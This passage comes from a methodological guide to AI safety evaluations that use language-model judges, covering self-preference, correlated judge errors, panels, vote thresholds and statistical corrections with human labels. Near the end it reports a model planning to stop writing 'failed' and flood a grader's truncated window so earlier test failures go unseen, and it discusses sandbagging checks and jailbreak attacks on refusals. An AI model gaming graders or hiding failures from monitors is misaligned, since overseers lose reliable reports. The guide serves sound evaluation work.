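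A safety judge steered in this way might flag its own model's acceptable outputs along with the failures. It would also gain no new knowledge, so it would still miss the errors it shares with the target.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried reminding the judge about self-preference, but this reversed none of its unjustified choices. Their table shows that the reminder reversed every justified choice, which is hard to reconcile with that result and may be a reporting error.

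### Use a judge from another developer

Mahbub and Feng recommend not using a model to judge its own outputs. Using a judge from another developer removes both self-preference and family preference, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

A more independent judge may catch fewer failures. If the target model catches 50% of its own failures and an older model from another developer catches 45%, switching to the older model would remove the favouritism but leave more failures undetected. The evaluator should compare candidate judges on known failures of the target, because overall accuracy can mislead. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, DeepSeek V3 was a more accurate judge overall than Llama 4 Scout, but it was less accurate than Scout when its own answer was the wrong one.

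Low measured bias can be a sign of poor judgment. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested 20 models and found almost no self-preference in Llama 3.2 3B. But when one response was clearly better, Llama picked it only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. Grok 4 Fast also showed little self-preference, yet it picked the better response 85% of the time, so an evaluator can get a fairer judge without giving up much ability.

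The evaluator should repeat these checks for each new version. DeepSeek's V3-0324 had a self-preference of 2 percentage points and its successor V3.2 had 23.

A judge run by another organisation may receive only the target's final output, because developers often keep a model's full reasoning private. If the target's reasoning contains a plan to deceive but its reply is plausible, that judge has little to flag. A developer can avoid this by running another company's open-weight model as the judge on its own servers and giving it the target's full reasoning.

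### Use a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed the large judge, showed less favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much.

Using a panel of judges reduces favouritism because a judge related to the target has only one vote. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a majority vote of judges from five model families lowered self-preference on verifiable instructions but did not eliminate it. The benefit came mainly from including accurate judges rather than from mixing families, though mixing families contributed some.

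A panel does much less about shared errors. If n judges have equally large errors and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. Nine uncorrelated judges count as nine votes, but nine judges with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.44 count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99. Adding judges with the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3 votes.

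The 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on answer pairs from RewardBench. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge 95.5%. This is consistent with Verga and colleagues' result, because a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to its best member. An evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best.

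Kohli also gave the panel three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On these, the panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the figure, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly. On one set, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy. A safety evaluator should therefore not treat a unanimous "no failure" verdict as near-certain.

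Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous questions, on which the human majority is not clearly right. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

Model family is a poor guide to which judges to combine. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a clearer benefit from mixing families. Its 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

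Measuring judges' errors directly works better than counting model families. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by the same formula. To find better panels of five and seven, they started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised a measure of panel diversity by 25% to 56% and panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the judges they removed had largely duplicated one another. An evaluator who selects a panel this way needs labelled examples and should test the chosen panel on fresh ones.

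More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes have helped less. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and also tried a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates. The best stable result closed about 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. Before the adjustment, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers warn that a bias shared by most judges stays in the consensus. If only one judge correctly detects a failure, the method could also pull its rating towards the others' incorrect ones.

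Choosing among outputs by the panel's score makes a shared error more damaging. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a system that generates K answers and keeps the one the panel scores highest. If the panel's average error behaves roughly like a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by an expected amount of at most

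√(2v × ln K)

plus any error that applies equally to all the answers. With a standard deviation of half a point, the limit is 1.2 points for 20 answers and 1.5 points for 100. A developer who picks the safest-looking of 20 model versions faces a similar problem, since the winner may be the one whose failures the judges miss. The developer can reduce it by keeping at least one judge, and preferably a different kind of measurement, out of training and selection.

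### Combine the verdicts

The rule for combining votes matters most when one judge misses failures that the others catch. Suppose two judges unrelated to the target each catch 80% of its failures, while a related judge catches 50%. Each judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Flagged rate if 10% fail | Flagged rate if 1% fail |
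|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags | 98% | 5.9% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| At least two flag | 80% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| All three flag | 32% | Under 0.01% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

On a panel of two unrelated judges and one related judge, counting an output as a failure when any judge flags it nearly cancels the effect of the related judge's blind spots, but it also combines all three judges' false alarms. If only 1% of outputs are failures, the flagged rate is almost seven times the true rate. A majority vote comes much closer to the true rate, but it catches no more failures than one unrelated judge would. Replacing the related judge with a third unrelated one would raise the share caught to 90%. If the vote must be unanimous, the panel misses every failure that the related judge misses.

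Correlated errors weaken the "any" rule. If the two unrelated judges miss the same 20% of failures and the related judge misses those too, the rule catches only 80%.

Averaging has a different weakness, because one very low score can cancel two high ones. Suppose three judges rate severity from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a failure. If the two unrelated judges each give a transcript 8 and the related judge gives it 2, the average is 6 and the transcript passes. A majority vote or the median would flag it. The average is better than a majority vote for comparing how serious the target's failures are, because yes-or-no votes don't record severity.

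No rule for combining the judges' votes does everything well. It is sensible to calculate the headline rate from the majority vote and have people read every transcript that any judge flagged. Publishing the individual votes also lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

### Two panels in use

Anthropic's Petri 2.0 averages the scores of three judges: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The two auditors are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

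The 1,086 scorings per target described earlier amount to far fewer independent observations. If the judges' errors correlated at 0.56, as those of three newer frontier models did on RewardBench, the three judges would provide as much information as 1.4 independent votes per transcript. The results also cover only 181 distinct scenarios, because both auditors run the same ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and a target, so it supplied a third of its own scores. GPT-5.2 had a close relative on the panel, while Grok 4 had none. Averaging reduces any favouritism by a single judge to a third, but what remains helps some targets and not others. That matters because Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many scenarios could provoke each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Anthropic could test for favouritism as Rein and colleagues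 did, by rescoring each target without its related judge.

Franco's panel avoids overlap between judges and targets. The targets were three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1), and the five judge models came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Other models rewrote 7,826 harmful requests to get past the targets' refusals, and an automatic scorer picked out the apparent successes. A success counted only if at least four of the five judges confirmed it.

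Franco published the results under every possible threshold. The table gives the share of 15,652 attempts against each model that counted as successful.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

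Fable 5 comes out safest at every vote threshold, but the order of the other two models depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough and better when three or more are required. The threshold affects the absolute rates even more. Opus 4.8's rate under the strictest rule is less than a seventh of its rate under the loosest.

Requiring four of five judges to agree was also stricter than it sounds, because Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20% of the apparent successes, while the other judges confirmed 58% to 67%. When Gemini voted no, all four of the others had to vote yes. In an earlier three-judge version, one judge confirmed almost everything, so its vote carried little information. Reporting how often each judge confirms an apparent success would reveal both problems.

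The panel also never saw the successful attacks that the automatic scorer had missed. If the scorer catches 80% of successful attacks and the panel confirms 80% of those, the evaluation counts only 64% of the successful attacks. To measure what the scorer misses, an evaluator can send the panel a random sample of the transcripts the scorer rejected.

### Replace the judge with a check

A program can detect some failures without a model judge. An evaluator can plant a fake password and search outgoing messages for it, compare the files before and after an agent's work, or run security tests on the code the agent wrote. Prose style doesn't affect these checks, and they aren't trained on the target's data. For the failures it covers, a correct check removes self-preference, family preference and any error the judge would have shared with the target.

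Where a direct check is available, such as running the tests on a program, even a very accurate judge is a poor substitute. In the programming results described earlier, GPT-5's verdicts were accurate overall, but it was far more lenient towards its own failures, a problem that running the tests avoids.

Checks can be too narrow. A search for the exact password misses an encoded copy, and a comparison of files misses a deletion that the agent attempted but lacked permission to complete. The evaluator should examine the commands an agent tried as well as their results. A check can also raise false alarms, such as by flagging a deletion that the user requested. A check written by a relative of the target may leave out the same cases that the target overlooks, so a person or an unrelated model should review it.

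Many safety failures leave no trace that a program can check for. A program can confirm that a reply to a suicidal user includes a crisis number, but not that the reply was caring, so the evaluator still needs a judge for such failures. Programs can measure how often that judge misses the failures they can detect, such as leaked passwords, but this rate may be a poor guide to how well it judges replies to a user in crisis.

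### Vary who writes the scenarios

A judge can only flag failures that occur during the evaluation. If the model that writes the scenarios shares the target's blind spots, it may never create situations where the target fails. In the earlier example of two medicines that are unsafe together, an auditor that lacks this information would have no reason to include the pair in a scenario, so even a perfect judge would report no failure.

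Petri 2.0 shows how much the scenarios can affect a score. Anthropic rewrote them and added a filter to make them more realistic, so that targets would be less likely to notice they were in a test. Several targets then looked safer because they took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, although neither the targets nor the judges had changed. The researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some targets missed them.

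Using auditors from two developers, as Petri does, gives some protection, especially if the evaluator reports the results for each auditor separately. A target that looks much safer with a related auditor than with an unrelated one needs more testing. The evaluator must also use the same auditors for all the targets being compared. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the attacker.

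People can supply situations that none of the models would think of. Anthropic advises scenario writers to draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. Real incidents involving the target or its predecessors are particularly useful because the developer's tests did not prevent them.

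## How to correct a measured failure rate with human labels

An evaluator who cannot find an independent judge can still measure their judge's errors by having people label some of the target's transcripts and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. The labels must come from outside the judges because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. This method corrects for errors whatever their cause, including both favouritism and shared error, unless the people make the same mistakes. It takes many labels, especially when failures are rare.

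### When a related judge is good enough

*Can I use the same model* (2025), part of the AI Evals FAQ that machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain publishes for developers, advises that using one model for both the main task and the judging is "usually fine", because judging is a different task and what ultimately matters is whether the verdicts match people's. Husain recommends asking the judge narrow yes-or-no questions and testing it against human labels set aside for the purpose. He suggests trying another model only if the judge does badly on that test, since adding a provider can take a lot of work.

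Correcting a failure rate with human labels is sound if the labels come from the target's own outputs. Self-preference and shared error distort the rate by making the judge pass failures. Sensitivity, the share of real failures the judge catches, already includes both effects when it is measured on this target's failures, so the correction works however the judge and target are related. The measurement no longer holds once the developer changes the target, the judge or the rubric. It also needs labels that nobody used to write the judge's prompt, because a prompt tuned on some examples will do better on those than on new ones.

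The test must report errors on failures and on acceptable outputs separately, as Husain advises, because a judge that misses most failures can still agree with people overall if failures are rare. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback on faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect. If 90% of the feedback were correct, a judge with those rates would still agree with people about 89% of the time.

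A small pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used one of the three models under test as the judge. The judge's safety-risk labels matched a person's on 72.2% of 54 outputs, but on none of the 11 the person labelled risky. Labelling every output safe would have matched the person's labels on 79.6%.

The labelled examples can also be too easy. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims and tested whether seven judges could tell when a claim went beyond its evidence. When set to ignore about 95% of purely cosmetic edits, the judges detected only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict. A simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of labelled conversations, so a judge could match many of those votes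 without understanding the answers. A safety evaluator can guard against this by including pairs of nearly identical transcripts, such as two replies that differ only in the dose of a medicine.

### Undo the judge's errors

The flagged rate r combines the failures the judge caught with its false alarms. Solving the earlier formula for the true failure rate p gives

p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

where s is the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

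In the earlier example, a judge flagged 6.8% of its own model's responses, with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 0.50. The correction gives (0.068 − 0.02) ÷ (0.50 − 0.02) = 10%, which is the true rate. But suppose the evaluator measured sensitivity on another model's outputs, where it was 0.80. The corrected rate is then 0.048 ÷ 0.78 = 6.2%, which is further from the truth than the raw 6.8% but looks more trustworthy because it uses human labels and a published formula. To avoid this error, the evaluator must measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate on the target's own transcripts.

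Fiedler shows with real data that a shared correction can make a comparison between models less accurate. On the biology questions described earlier, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. Using separate labels for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

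That interval is so wide because the correction divides by s − f, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so any error in the inputs grows about elevenfold. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison. The comparison can be wrong even when two models have similar values. On mathematics questions, the values were statistically indistinguishable and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind.

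The share of failures in the labelled set can differ from the share in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates on failures and on acceptable outputs are the same in both sets. An evaluator can therefore add extra failures to the labelled set to measure s more precisely.

A judge's raw failure rate can be close to correct for one target and far off for another, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The published percentages imply that 96 responses were failures and that the judge flagged 90, of which 73 were real failures. The judge's overall rate was nearly right because its 23 misses and 17 false alarms nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, it would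 flag about 19% of responses from a target that fails 5% of the time.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate has three sources of error: the limited number of judged transcripts, and the limited numbers of labels behind s and f. Lee and colleagues' formula, rewritten for failures, gives

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀) ÷ (s − f)

n is the number of judged transcripts, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled acceptable outputs. With 1,000 judged transcripts, 50 labelled failures and 200 labelled acceptable outputs, the example's corrected rate is 10% with a margin of error of 5.7 points. Judging an unlimited number of transcripts would reduce the margin only to 4.6 points.

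If people instead labelled 250 random transcripts and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin would be 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. A random sample of 200 examples from a target that fails 10% of the time would include only about 20 failures. If the judge caught 16 of them, its sensitivity would be 0.80, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

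With too few labels, the correction can give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels. In a safety evaluation, a negative rate means r is below the estimated f, so false alarms could account for every flag. The evaluator should report the upper end of the interval rather than a rate of zero.

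The correction fails if the judge never flags anything, because s, f and r are then all zero and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated check on a system that takes food and drink orders. People found 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the check flagged none of them.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had based the pass-or-fail check only on crashes and fixed rules. An evaluator should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the published number, including any thresholds and filters applied after the judge.

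*judgy*, a free Python library, calculates the Rogan-Gladen correction with a confidence interval. In its documentation, a pass is the positive result, so the "true negative rate" in its formula is the judge's sensitivity to failures.

### Label what the judge passed

Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts never see the judge's misses. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this bias makes a test look more sensitive than it is.

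Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts and passes 9,800. Reviewers read all 200 flagged transcripts and confirm 150 failures. They also read a random 500 of the passed transcripts and find 10 failures, or 2%. At that rate, the judge missed about 196 failures among the 9,800. The estimated total is 346 failures, so the failure rate is about 3.5% and the judge's sensitivity is about 43% (150 ÷ 346).

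A common mistake is to calculate sensitivity from the reviewed transcripts alone, which gives 150 ÷ 160, or 94%. Each failure in the passed sample represents 19.6 transcripts, so it must count 19.6 times. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the same scaling for medical tests, called the Begg and Greenes method.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten failures. The 95% interval runs from about 95 to 360 missed failures, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30% to 61%.

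Even if reviewers found no failures in the 500, the judge could still have missed some. If a share q of the passed transcripts were failures, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, so at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 59 missed failures. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 72%, even though the sample estimate would be 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* used simulations to show that standard corrections are inadequate when reviewers find few missed cases.

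This design has an advantage over the Rogan-Gladen correction because it gives the failure rate directly, by adding the confirmed failures to the estimated misses, and uses only labels from the target being evaluated. No error rate from another model can therefore enter the calculation.

### Find rare failures with fewer labels

A random sample of the transcripts the judge passed consists mostly of acceptable ones, so stratified sampling can make better use of the human labels. The evaluator divides the transcripts into groups, or strata, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each label by the number of transcripts it represents.

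Suppose the judge also gave each transcript a score, and 800 of the 9,800 that passed did so narrowly. If 20% of these and 0.4% of the other 9,000 are failures, there are again 196 misses. The estimate is most precise when the 500 labels are split between the two groups in proportion to each group's size times √(q(1 − q)), where q is its failure rate. That means about 180 labels for the narrow passes and 320 for the rest. The margin of error falls from about 120 missed failures to 78. Without this split, the same margin would take about 2.4 times as many labels. The evaluator will not know the failure rates in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a small pilot.

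*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also recommends labelling extra borderline cases. With a related judge, the clear passes still need many labels, because if the judge and target share a mistaken belief, the judge may pass the resulting failure with full confidence. Other signals can help divide the cases into strata for labelling, such as an unrelated judge's verdict, a user's complaint or a topic on which earlier versions failed.

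*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, constrains them, and allows them to differ between strata. Such constraints help when labels are scarce, but constraints based on another target's outputs could rule out the low sensitivity that the evaluator needs to detect.

Even these methods have too little data when failures are very rare. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% requires labelling about 3,000 random outputs and finding no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses this by making failures more common, sampling them, and calculating the original rate from those samples. With the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no failures for most targets. The method depends on the amplified failures resembling the real ones. Where they overlapped least, estimates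 based on reweighting the samples were far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure dominated the result.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of cheap verdicts with a small number of reliable labels:

1. The judge scores all the target's transcripts.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. The evaluator compares the judge's flagged rate in the sample with its flagged rate overall.
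4. The evaluator adjusts the human failure rate for the difference.

As a formula,

estimate = human failure rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in sample)

Suppose people find failures in 10.0% of 500 sampled transcripts. The judge flags 7.0% of the sample but 6.8% of all 10,000 transcripts, so the sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the full set. With a weight λ of 1, we subtract the whole 0.2-point difference, and the estimate is 10.0 − 0.2 = 9.8%. This equals the judge's 6.8% plus the 3.0 points by which it fell short of the human rate in the sample.

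The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.50, the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the margin of error from 2.6 points with the labels alone to 2.2. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, the best weight is zero and the estimate is the failure rate from the human labels alone, but the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes very unstable.

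Fiedler found that prediction-powered inference worked best of the methods tested. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, at about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the method more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts. In its basic form, it needs a random sample from the target under test, so an evaluator cannot simply add extra failures to the labelled set.

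### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such method can gain. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then n human labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

human labels used alone. They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the target succeeds. In that case a judge can at best halve the labels needed, however many transcripts it reads.

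In a safety evaluation, the condition means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the target has failures. The evaluator needs human labels to find the judge's mistakes, and if those are as common as the target's failures, estimating the judge's error is about as hard as estimating the failure rate directly.

The limit matters most when failures are rare. This table applies the formula to judges with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

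| Target's failure rate | Judge's sensitivity | Share of verdicts that are wrong | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 3.8% | 263 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 6.8% | 149 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 2.2% | 129 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 110 |

The first judge reduces the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two because it errs much less often than the target fails. When the target fails 1% of the time, the same judge errs more often than the target fails, and it saves less than a quarter of the labels.

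The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, random sampling and an unbiased estimate that uses only the verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. Stratified sampling can do somewhat better, though in their tests, using the judge rarely cut the number of labels a stratified sample needed by more than half. The limit also disappears when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example when a transcript plainly shows an agent deleting files against instructions.

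In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the target, so it remains if both improve together.

### Test whether the rate is below a limit

Developers sometimes need to show only that a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the Rogan-Gladen approach for this purpose. They calculate the flagged rate the judge would produce at that limit, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in s and f. The target passes if its own flagged rate is below the lowered rate.

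If the true failure rate were at the 5% limit, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.05 = 5.9% of transcripts. With 10,000 judged transcripts and 500 labelled ones, of which 25 are failures, allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold for passing to 4.6% flagged, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 3.4%. A test using only 500 random human labels would also require a rate of about 3.4%, so this judge adds almost nothing.

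The correction works better with a more accurate judge. Feng and colleagues found that their test considerably outperformed human labels alone when the judge was reliable, including on a set of safety responses. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may fail when failures are rare, and that using the same labels to choose the judge and run the test makes false passes more likely.

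### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human labels are correct, and small labelling errors have large effects when failures are rare. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of acceptable transcripts as failures, a sample of 500 passed transcripts will contain about 5 false failures. Scaling up to all 9,800 passed transcripts adds about 98 false failures to the estimate.

A second reviewer should check a random sample of the first reviewer's labels, including both failures and non-failures. Checking only the reported failures would remove false ones but leave the first reviewer's misses, which is verification bias again. Neither reviewer should see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the judge. The judge's biases can also enter the labels in the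 less visible ways described earlier.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what should count as a failure. If one reviewer finds 6 failures among the 500 passed transcripts and another finds 14, the estimated number of missed failures is 118 or 274. Averaging these to 196 would suggest more precision than the labels have. The evaluator should publish both figures, or settle the disputed rule in the rubric and have both reviewers label the sample again.

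## How to read a safety report in which a developer's models judged each other

Readers of a published safety report can rarely label the target's transcripts themselves, so they have to assess the judges from what the developer discloses. The main source is usually a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and their results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, is a useful example because it is detailed and Claude models did much of the judging. Its main alignment finding is that Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures and was similar to Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best-aligned model at the time.

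### Which models judged Opus 4.8

| Task | Claude model | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise training transcripts and rate how concerning they were | Opus 4.7 | Several hundred thousand transcripts |
| Probe the target's behaviour in simulated scenarios (the "behavioural audit") | Mythos Preview and a helpful-only variant of Opus 4.7 | About 2,600 sessions |
| Score how well the target followed Anthropic's constitution, its description of Claude's intended values | Opus 4.7 | About 1,000 transcripts |
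| Look for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities | Mythos Preview | 780 transcripts |
| Review the draft alignment assessment | Mythos Preview | One near-final draft |

Anthropic developed all of these judges as well as the target, Opus 4.8. It also uses the constitution in training, so a gap in the constitution's account of good behaviour could affect both judge and target. Opus 4.7 is also the target's immediate predecessor. The helpful-only variant of Opus 4.7 lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected this to make it good at drawing out misuse, but it might also make it a more lenient judge of misuse. Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.8, which should help it catch some mistakes that Opus 4.8 could not recognise.

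The card is unclear about which model scored the audit. The main text mentions an unnamed "separate judge model", but the captions under the results say that the two investigator models both conducted and scored the sessions. The captions most naturally mean that each investigator scored the sessions it had run. If so, the two sets of scores come from different transcripts, and comparing them would not show how often two judges agree about the same behaviour.

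Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, and that switching between them never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is a weak test, because a difference that was significant with one investigator and disappeared with the other would still pass.

The captions also imply that the same two investigators tested the older models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If so, Mythos Preview scored itself, and the variant of Opus 4.7 scored a very close relative. Any self-preference would have helped those older models and made Opus 4.8's improvement look smaller than it was.

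### The objection to related judges

When the models that screen, probe and score a target all come from one family, they may agree because of traits they share rather than because their verdicts are right. Opus 4.7 helped with all three tasks. If it failed to recognise some kind of misconduct, it could omit that misconduct from its training summaries, fail to create situations that provoke it, and give it a good score when it occurred.

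Anthropic warns that the constitution scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. But it doubts that bias explains much of Opus 4.8's high scores, and cites as evidence its self-preference test, which changes only the stated author.

That test cannot detect shared reasoning. It found no significant bias in Opus 4.8, but the judge in the constitution test was Opus 4.7, which showed a small but significant bias towards text labelled as Claude's, of up to 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

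Even so, this bias probably does not explain why Opus 4.8 was the best model, or statistically tied with the best, on all 15 dimensions of the constitution. The test compared only Claude models, so a preference for Claude would have raised all their scores. If the judge preferred its own reasoning, that should have helped Opus 4.7 most.

Training is a more plausible source of trouble. A target trained on a judge's verdicts can score well with that judge without behaving better, as Wang found with school mathematics. Anthropic states that its evaluations do not reuse the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. This is a useful safeguard, but the same model may still have supplied training rewards. The card describes the constitution graders as specific enough to serve as a training signal but does not state whether they were used as one.

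The question matters more for Opus 4.8 because it sometimes reasoned about its graders. In roughly 0.1% of the training episodes reviewed, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In one case during internal use, a grader that received only the last 400 kilobytes of a transcript kept rejecting its work because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that window.

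### Which evidence is separate from the judges

A source of evidence is a separate measurement channel if it can be right when the judge is wrong. The card has several, though most of them also involve Claude models.

Human readers provide a check separate from the model judges, but only on the transcripts they read. Researchers inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and the whole assessment drew on more than a hundred hours of expert time. Reading 1,000 transcripts in 100 hours would leave six minutes for each, and a single audit session can contain dozens of conversations.

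In the test for deliberate underperformance, a researcher followed up on only the five transcripts that Mythos Preview had scored above set thresholds. The low thresholds made missed failures less likely, but this procedure could not reveal any failures among the other 775 transcripts. If the researcher had read a random 150 of those and found no failures, that would have shown, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 2% of the 775 were failures.

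Feedback from pilot users depends less on Claude, since users can notice a problem without a judge flagging it first. They complained that the model was overconfident, paused unnecessarily and deleted files that arguably did not need deleting. Anthropic noted that some of this feedback did not match its measurements, but saw no important contradiction. Those mismatches would be a good place to look for failures that the judges missed.

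A model's internal activations can contain evidence that is missing from the transcript. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, recorded activations at fifty random tokens in each, and used a tool to translate them into short descriptions. It then used a Claude-based classifier to label whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the activations suggested awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

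This 5% suggests that a judge reading only the text would miss something, but it is not comparable with the earlier 0.1%, which counted only visible attempts to work out how to satisfy a grader. The activations are a separate source of data, but the classifier that interprets them is another relative of the target. Anthropic does not yet trust this method to give precise rates.

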